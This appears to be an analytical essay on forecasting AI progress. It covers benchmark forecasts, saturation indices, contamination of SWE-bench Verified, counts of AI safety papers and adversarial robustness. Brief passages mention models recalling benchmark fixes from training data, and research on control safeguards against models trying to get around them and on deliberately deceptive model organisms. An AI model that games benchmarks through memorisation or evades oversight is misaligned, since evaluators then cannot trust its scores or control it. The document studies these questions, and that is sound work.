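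Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark, which was the contest's measure of safety. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety lagged. The shortfall was under four points and within the forecasters' range, so it is weak evidence on its own, though researchers had been working on robustness for years.

Forecasters did better in a 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI scored the predictions of its 421 participants, most of whom had some experience in AI. The survey asked for the best scores by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research:

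| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

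The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some participants had an advantage because the survey, several weeks after it opened, added scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench Verified score to 71.7%. Epoch AI attributes the Cybench error partly to forecasters who relied on their sense that the test was hard instead of extending its trend, and partly to a mistaken belief that companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking.

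People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can therefore predict next year's scores accurately without knowing what those scores will lead to. FrontierMath scores jumped in the year before AI began solving famous open problems in large numbers. The scores were a better hint of this than the historical rate of proofs, but nobody could tell from them which problems AI would solve or when.

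The same forecasters were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The questions closest to AI safety were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy, a model's ability to act without human control, would do the same. Both levels rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, from medium to high, though forecasters gave this only a 30% chance. Many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with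 only basic training.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but their success with benchmark scores did not carry over to these questions. A fourth question, on a model's ability to persuade people, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

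## Benchmark saturation as a sign of progress

Forecasting a benchmark score makes sense only while the score has room to rise. Saturation sometimes means that the problem is solved, but the models may also have seen the answers during training, or the questions they still fail may be faulty.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, a test on which the top five models all score about 40% has stagnated, and a better technique could separate the models again. The definition doesn't mention human performance, because models can exceed the human level and still differ from one another.

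### Plateaus that ended

Many benchmark plateaus are temporary. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language, using results from Papers With Code, a website that recorded the scores in AI papers. Software grouped 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, rose fairly steadily. Another 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

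Roughly speaking, 619 curves had a long flat stretch, and 39% of these stretches had already ended in a jump when the data were collected. Ott and colleagues concluded that benchmark progress was "rather unpredictable" and prone to sudden bursts.

A benchmark's performance curve may flatten because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the ceiling. The curve looks much the same in each case, but only the last is saturation. Loss of interest is common. About half of the benchmarks studied had results from fewer than three dates, and from 2019 a large number of language benchmarks had no new records.

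A flat curve can also result from missing data. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers, found 14 that set a record, and estimated from these that the website had captured about a third of all record results. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 papers, but it means some plateaus on the website were probably caused by missing results.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues replaced the shape of the curve with a number calculated from a single leaderboard. Let s₁ be the top model's score and s₅ the fifth model's, both as fractions, on a benchmark with n questions. Each score has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of questions:

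SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / nₑ), where nₑ = n^α

The quantity nₑ is an effective test size. Setting α to 1 would count every question, but the default is 0.5, so that nₑ is the square root of n. The next step divides the gap between the two models by its own standard error, which gives the normalised range R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The saturation index is then:

S = e^(−R²)

If the gap is tiny compared with the error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high if S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 up to 0.7, low from 0.01 up to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

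Suppose the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions. By default, the 1,000 questions count as about 32, so the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points. The 2-point gap then gives R = 0.28 and S = 0.93, which is very high saturation. If all 1,000 questions count, the same scores give a standard error of 1.3 points, R = 1.56 and S = 0.09, which is low saturation.

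The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The default values of S below come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the last column shows them recalculated with the full test size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S, default | S, full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed questions, updated regularly | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
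| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The order of the five benchmarks hardly changes, but three count as highly saturated under the default setting and only LiveBench does with the full test size. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern across all 60 benchmarks they studied. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. Using the top three models instead of the top five also left the ranking largely intact, and 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for judging whether one is saturated.

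They chose the default because test sizes in their sample ran from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise have looked unsaturated almost automatically. This is a reasonable way to make benchmarks comparable, but treating 1,000 questions as 32 makes real differences between models look like noise. Counting every question would instead make some noise look like real differences, because the formula ignores how scores vary with the way a tester sets up the model.

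The names of the bands can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically alike if R is below 1.96, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, which corresponds to an S above about 0.02. By that rule, the top models on Humanity's Last Exam are statistically alike at the default setting, even though the benchmark's saturation is labelled "low".

The most serious limitation of S for dating a milestone is that it doesn't check the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, yet its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated when they discuss it individually, but they still place it in the group with very high saturation.

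### What saturated benchmarks have in common

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. These counts use the default weighting. Using the full test size could lower them but not raise them.

A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and Akhtar and colleagues looked for those that were associated with saturation. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a model that included all the properties. The link with test size is partly due to the formula for the saturation index, S, which includes the number of questions, n. If two benchmarks have the same scores, the one with more questions always gets the lower index.

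The paper's claims about benchmark age vary in strength, and its figures fit the more cautious wording better. The introduction says that age and size "strongly predict" saturation, and a later section calls age the strongest factor. But in the direct comparison, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the paper describes this trend as modest and not statistically significant.

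Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks whose papers had more citations were more saturated, but older papers have had longer to collect citations. Once they controlled for age, the correlation was 0.22 and no longer significant (p = 0.12). Neither the speed at which a benchmark gained citations nor the number of company reports that used it was a better predictor. A sample of 60 could miss a modest effect, so citations may still have some predictive value, but not enough to forecast when a benchmark will saturate.

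Keeping the test questions secret did not clearly slow saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but they also reject, based on their data, the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, too few to rule it out. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

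The study compares old and new benchmarks at a single point in time instead of following each one from its release, so it does not provide a typical lifespan that a forecaster could apply to a new benchmark.

### A full benchmark that marked a real advance

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, the benchmark in Steinhardt's contest on which the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. In the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, or 491 to 496 problems solved. This meets both conditions, since almost no problems are left to solve.

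The scores alone can't show that models had learned to do mathematics. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue with MATH-500, so some problems or answers had probably entered the training data. But in 2026 AI solved famous open problems, which had no published solutions to copy. This is convincing evidence that mathematical ability improved, however much contamination raised the MATH-500 scores.

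The saturation of MATH-500 shows when several companies' models could solve nearly all competition problems of this kind, which was a modest milestone. It does not show when the larger advance that followed took place, because even a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could score at most 0.8 points higher on the benchmark than the leader in that table.

### SWE-bench Verified

A plateau is much harder to interpret when the questions are faulty and the answers are public, as with SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those that seemed unfair. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI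 Coding Leaderboards*, describes how its scores became a regular part of product launches and sales presentations.

Progress then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public list of results, shows four models from different releases at 80.9%, 80.8%, 80.6% and 80.2% by late February 2026. For the first and last of these scores, the index is above 0.99 by default and 0.92 with the full test size, so the benchmark looks highly saturated.

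To check whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions because of details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

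About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the plateau just above 80% would be true saturation at a ceiling created by bad tests.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 benchmark tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which helped it guess an unstated requirement. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

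OpenAI was competing with the companies whose models led the benchmark, so outside evidence is valuable. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models small parts of each task description and asked experts to judge whether the responses contained information the models had not been given. For every model, the experts saw signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

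The lower figure is safer, because the higher one includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows a popular project well could often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models named the right file in up to 76% of cases for SWE-bench tasks, but also in up to 53% for files outside the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much the models depended on familiarity with the projects. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, reordering its code, and rewriting some passages without changing what they did. Success rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. To check whether the disguise had just made the code harder to read, they also applied it to newer tasks, written after the models' release, and success rates did not fall.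 This is good evidence that memory inflated the scores on the older tasks. It also suggests that most of the models' performance was genuine, although none of the four models was among the highest-scoring of 2026.

Meanwhile, the plateau ended. A new Claude model reached 87.6% in April 2026, and by June the best score was 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). A model with that score must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it passed every other task in the benchmark. It may have memorised unstated requirements or become better at guessing them from the surrounding code. The engineers may also have wrongly judged some tasks impossible. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, and Anthropic reports in its release notes, quoted by Ganhotra, that its memorisation checks "flag a subset of problems" in the benchmark.

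Part of the plateau may also have come from how people ran the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to the software that lets models work on the tasks, and a change to the limits on how much text they could produce. Scores improved significantly, although the tasks were essentially the same.

If the top five models are the 87.6% model and the four highest scorers in the June table, S had fallen to about 0.4 by June. By this measure, SWE-bench Verified became more useful just after OpenAI abandoned it. But the index measures only how far apart the models' scores are, so it doesn't show whether skill or memorization separates them.

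OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation five months after it was made. Some of the faults could raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

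Models do much worse on some code they can't have seen. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best model completed 38.8% of its attempts at tasks from companies' private code. The test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so leakage may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to read 95.5% as the share of ordinary programming work that a model can do.

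### What a saturation date measures

Even a sound benchmark can saturate long after the milestone it is supposed to mark, which is the date when the first model passes a stated score. If the best model scores 99% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 70%, S is almost zero, although the best model has clearly solved the task. S will approach 1 only when four competitors catch up.

The date when a model first reaches the stated score is meaningful if people have checked the questions for errors and the result holds on new questions written after the model's training. The stated score should also be below the highest that a correct solver could get, which requires auditing the questions before any model reaches that score. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, when scores had already levelled off. If an earlier audit had found the same 82 faulty tasks, forecasters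 could have predicted scores on the other 418 separately.

Without such checks, saturation marks only the point at which a benchmark stops being a useful measure. Knowing this still helps, because further small gains then carry little information and researchers need a harder or cleaner test. But a forecaster can't join scores from the old and new tests into one curve without testing the same models on both. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, began at 23.3% when scores on SWE-bench Verified were far higher. The same applies to safety benchmarks, which also raise the question of whether a high score means that a model is safe.

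## How much AI safety research there is, and what the counts miss

Estimates of the size of the AI safety literature differ by more than a factor of 100. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found 383 papers in a search that ended in November 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of the field, which also affect how fast it seems to grow and which part of it looks largest.

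### The narrowest and the broadest count

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus for AI papers with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. After adding search terms and following references from 11 influential papers, they had 2,783 candidate papers. They read these and dropped any that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. The largest group among the remaining 383 papers deals with noisy data and outliers, which other counts treat as ordinary reliability research.

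ETO counts as AI safety research any work focused on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes robustness, explainability, biased data, user training and much of the study of how people interact with machines. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and the team wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to imitate their judgement. The team kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on those labels.

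ETO mentions using the year of publication as one clue. That may help classify individual articles, but it makes trends harder to measure. If a recent date makes an article more likely to count as AI safety, some of the measured growth comes from the classifier.

By this definition, the literature slightly more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 (up 312%), growing by about a third each year. It still made up only about 2% of AI research. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reported 315% growth from 2017 to 2022, on a total of about 30,000 articles.

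ETO's 2026 edition covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author. ETO gives this as 21% of all safety articles, so the total must be between 55,000 and 58,000. The same calculation for all of AI gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles, so about 3% of AI articles are on safety.

The 2% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the new edition also uses an improved database, with better records of where authors work. The American figures show the effect. The previous edition put the American share at 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The new American total is lower, even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing. Only a change in the data or the method can explain that, so forecasters shouldn't combine the two editions into one series.

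ETO also found that safety articles were cited more, 28 times on average against 16 for AI articles in general. In the 2026 figures, this holds within each of the nine countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists, from about 10% more citations in the United Kingdom to almost twice as many in Japan, so the mix of countries can't fully explain the difference. But a small minority of articles receives most of the citations. About 14% of the American safety articles were among the most cited in the world for their year, and these received two-thirds of all citations to American safety articles. The rest averaged about 18 each. Rapid growth also raises citation counts, because an article in a growing field has more later articles to cite it.

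### Two counts of conference papers

Conference counts start from a fixed list of accepted papers, so the total number of papers is not in dispute. A 2026 count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 onwards. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 55,794 accepted papers as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. *Whose Safety?* used similar classes for ten conferences, including those three.

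| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and its safety share is the same as at the other two conferences, the full-year total will be about 1,440.

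The two series agree closely, and both show the number of safety papers rising more than 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two series could easily contain the same mistakes. They cover many of the same papers, and both teams used models from the same company, DeepSeek, that read only titles and abstracts.

The three-conference total also grew far faster than ETO's. It rose 11-fold between 2019 and 2023, while ETO's quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. ETO's definition includes robustness, bias and explainability, which were already widely studied in 2018. The conference counts concentrate on the safety of highly capable systems, which few conference papers covered in 2019. The total that year was only nine, so even a modest increase in papers would produce a high growth rate.

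Most of the new papers come from outside the organisations set up to work on AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. By one estimate, the number of people doing technical work at safety organisations doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. The estimate misses many academics, but the difference in growth is too large for this to matter much. If a result depends on a few specialised teams, the paper count mostly measures other people's work.

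Even careful classification leaves much to judgement. The first pass in *Whose Safety?* kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. A second pass dropped those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182. To test the labels, the researchers repeated both steps on samples using a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions, but on only 85% of second-pass decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough. Because most papers pass the second step, the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. With another model, the total might well have been a few hundred papers higher or lower.

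Two counts can also give similar results but include different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and their workshops, kept those that matched one of 216 keywords, and then had a language model check the matches. This left 2,874 purely safety papers, or 2.8% of the total. *Whose Safety?* found 3.1% in its own collection.

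*Whose Safety?* matched the two sets of papers by title. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's method had labelled as safety, its own first pass classed only 27% as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The labels differ mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Some papers, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning, also use safety vocabulary in another sense. Someone who saw only the two percentages would reasonably have concluded that the teams agreed about what AI safety is.

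### Which subfield came first

The choice of definition also changes how the field appears to have developed. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, by contrast, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% by 2025, while work on attacking, defending, controlling and testing models rose from 18% to 60%.

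Two of the rules in *Whose Safety?* explain this. Robustness research counts as safety if it concerns language models or AI agents, but as reliability if it concerns a narrow vision model. Interpretability research counts as safety if it offers a general insight into how models work, even if it studies a toy model. In 2020, much robustness research was about image classifiers, so the first rule excluded it. The second rule included interpretability research on equally modest systems.

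The 56% also came from a small sample, 19 of 34 papers. If the classifier had included 20 more papers about attacks on image classifiers, robustness would have been the largest subfield and the interpretability share would have been 35%. The three-conference count also has a separate class for reliability, but its model evidently included more robustness papers.

Suppose a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025. *Whose Safety?* would count only her later work as AI safety, although she may have used similar methods to study a similar question throughout. Some of the apparent shift from understanding models to attacking them is therefore a change in which models researchers study. The rule is defensible, since an attack on a chatbot is closer to the risks AI companies say they worry about. But a forecaster who wants to know whether robustness research is growing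 should count all of it, whatever the model.

### Work that never reaches a conference

Some of the best-known safety agendas hardly appear in the conference data. The three-conference count covers eight years and includes nine papers on control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. It includes five papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. Two papers are on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection.

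The counts miss much of the work on these subjects, which comes out as forum posts, workshop papers, preprints and company reports. *Whose Safety?* leaves out workshops and also the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many new safety tests probably appear. That may be one reason it found only 11 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, compared with 55 in the three-conference count, which also covers more years.

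ETO's database is much larger but has a similar gap. Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes Robert Bosch, best known for car parts, with 93 articles, and Baidu, in tenth place with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although both did some of the most influential safety research of the period. ETO can't count research they keep private, and an article count treats a long technical report the same as a short conference paper.

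Following citations also misses some research. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newcomer to the field started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then confidently classified about 3,000 as AI safety. The method missed some interpretability papers because readers had cited the web pages where they first appeared, leaving the arXiv versions with almost no citations. Most forum posts have no formal citations to follow.

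Even people who look for unconventional work tend to miss it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) aimed to include early ideas but says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one could already write a paper about. New agendas often haven't reached that stage, and a forecaster would most like to notice them before they do.

The counts can mislead a forecast because the share of research they miss changes as a subject becomes respectable. If they always missed half of the research, the trend would still be right. But when researchers who used to post on forums begin submitting to conferences, the count rises even if they do no more research than before. Some of the growth since 2023 may have come from this shift, though nobody has a good count of forum posts to compare it with.

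### Research that companies hold back

Companies also delay or withhold research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals.

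Most relevant to safety, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* reports DeepMind's response that, under the changes, researchers learn early on which work they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. All of these accounts go back to one newspaper story about one company, so they don't establish how common the practice is.

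An embargo has a limited effect on a trend. In a literature that grows by a third each year, holding back every paper for six months would lower the annual count by about 13%, and growth would then continue at the old rate. Selective withholding is a much bigger problem because finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research. If companies published the tests their models passed and withheld the ones they failed, the literature would show steady progress whether or not the models were getting safer. Readers couldn't detect this from a paper count or a chart of published scores.

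### More papers per researcher

A paper count is a useful measure of effort only if a paper takes about the same amount of work each year. Language models have made papers easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect from 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024.

They had one of OpenAI's models rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and used the differences to detect later abstracts that a model had probably helped write. They counted a researcher as a user of language models from the first such abstract onwards. They compared users' output before and after that date with the output of similar researchers who showed no sign of using a model.

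On arXiv, users posted 36% more papers after adoption than the comparison would predict. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. By group, it ranged from 24% for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia, who probably gain more from help with English.

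These figures may overstate the effect of the tools, because someone starting an unusually productive period has more reason to try a writing tool and more papers in which it might show up. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity, and they don't claim to have shown causation. They also left core AI subjects out of this estimate, to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research, so the figure for AI safety could be higher or lower. But the data end in mid-2024, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

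The second finding, on quality, is that more complex writing went with a better chance of later appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints written without a language model, but a worse chance among those written with one. Kusumegi and colleagues scored complexity from the length of the sentences and words in each abstract. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, so it holds in machine learning too.

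Complex writing used to be a weak sign of careful work. Now that anyone can produce it in seconds, reviewers can infer little from it, and in papers written with a language model it is a slightly bad sign. So reviewers have lost one quick way to judge papers at a time when conferences have more of them to review.

According to the figures in *Whose Safety?*, ICLR and ICML together accepted 4,870 papers in 2024, 7,033 in 2025 and 11,979 in 2026, with the last increase being 70%. Acceptance rates at the leading conferences have stayed between 20% and 30%, which implies 40,000 to 60,000 submissions to the two conferences in 2026. Nobody has worked out how much of this growth comes from language models and how much from the number of people entering AI.

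If every researcher adopted the tools, a 36% increase in output would equal about 13 months of growth at the rate in ETO's data. Someone looking for a turning point around 2023 or 2024 might mistake that increase for one. But it can't explain why the number of safety papers more than tripled in a year, and it can't by itself explain the rise in their share of accepted papers, because the tools help authors on every topic.

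AI safety's share of AI research is safer to use than the number of papers, but language models can distort it too. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated the use of language models in 1.12 million papers up to September 2024. Use was growing fastest in computer science, and was higher in crowded research areas and among authors who often post preprints. AI safety has become a crowded part of computer science, so language models may have raised its output by more than that of AI research in general.

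*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Some words surged after 2022, but most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued much as before. This suggests that these tools have changed the average paper less than one might fear. It doesn't show how many of the papers would exist without language models, since a field could produce twice as many papers of the same kind as before.

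Two of their results matter for the indicators. The word "delve", a well-known sign of machine writing, peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply, so a detector that relies on such words will miss more machine-written text each year. Reference lists were also growing well before 2022. In computer science, the average list grew from 682 words to 1,261 over the period. As papers cite more work, the average paper collects more citations without becoming more influential.

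### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the research as well as the writing. *Whose Safety?*, one of the counts, used language models to classify 69,290 papers, which would have taken a team of people months. A Claude model also helped to find related work and review the code and results. Models can do many other AI safety research tasks, such as writing test questions or running an experiment on a series of models.

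A writing tool multiplies what each researcher produces. Once everyone has it, output should be higher and its growth should settle down again, so an analyst can roughly correct for the change. Research by AI agents is harder to correct for because its quantity depends on spending on computing. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one day, almost as many as the 744 AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in all of 2025. If a company did the same for AI safety, that one decision could double the annual count, and nobody could have predicted the increase from earlier trends.

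At the same time, the old relation between papers and results would no longer hold. Forecasts from growth curves assume that a given number of papers represents a certain amount of understanding. If agents run thousands of small variations on known experiments, the number of papers will grow faster than understanding. The opposite error is also possible, since agents might solve an important problem in one paper after very little visible activity. In either case, a rule fitted to data from before 2023 would be based on a different way of doing research.

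Changing the model that classifies papers can cause a smaller version of the same problem. A newer model may count different papers as AI safety research, so anyone who adds a year to one of these series should reclassify the earlier years with the same model. Otherwise, a shift in the counts could come from the new model rather than from the field.

### Counts that bring rewards

People also change their behaviour when a count affects their careers or funding. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim for it. Researchers rewarded for publishing more papers can split one result into three, and those rewarded for working on AI safety can describe their existing work as AI safety. Relabelling work this way is especially easy because most of the classifiers use only the title and abstract, which researchers can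 write however they like.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write them mainly to collect citations and get good jobs. This is the impression of someone who had spent a month in the field, and a similar complaint could be made about most academic subjects. Such motives would explain why papers have multiplied so much faster than staff at safety organisations, but so would a sincere interest among academics in a subject that had become important. Nobody has measured how much of the growth in AI safety papers comes from career motives.

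*Whose Safety?* provides some evidence that authors are not increasingly relabelling unrelated papers by adding a sentence about safety. If they were, its second pass should have rejected a growing proportion of the papers its first pass kept, but that proportion fell. The share of all accepted papers that passed both rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share that passed only the first stayed at about 1.5% to 2%. This doesn't rule out more thorough relabelling, since an author can just as easily make safety the stated purpose of a whole abstract.

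A funder could check whether the share of useful safety papers is changing by paying experts to read a random sample from each year. The experts would read each paper in full, without knowing its date, and judge whether it would help to make an AI system safer. A few hundred papers would be enough to show a large change. The funder should not tie grants to the score, because authors would start writing to please the experts.

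## Adversarial robustness: ten years of papers and scores

Adversarial robustness is the one AI safety agenda with both a long publication record and a benchmark that has stayed the same for years. That makes it the most direct test of whether more papers bring better results.

An image classifier may correctly label a photograph of a cat, then call it a dog after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that such changes can often reduce a classifier from superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Higher accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

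RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, ranks defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8. A model's score is the share of 10,000 test pictures that it still labels correctly after a standard set of four attacks. If someone finds a more effective attack on a model, the leaderboard shows the lower score. A model with no defence gets 94.78% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

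### Papers and scores since 2018

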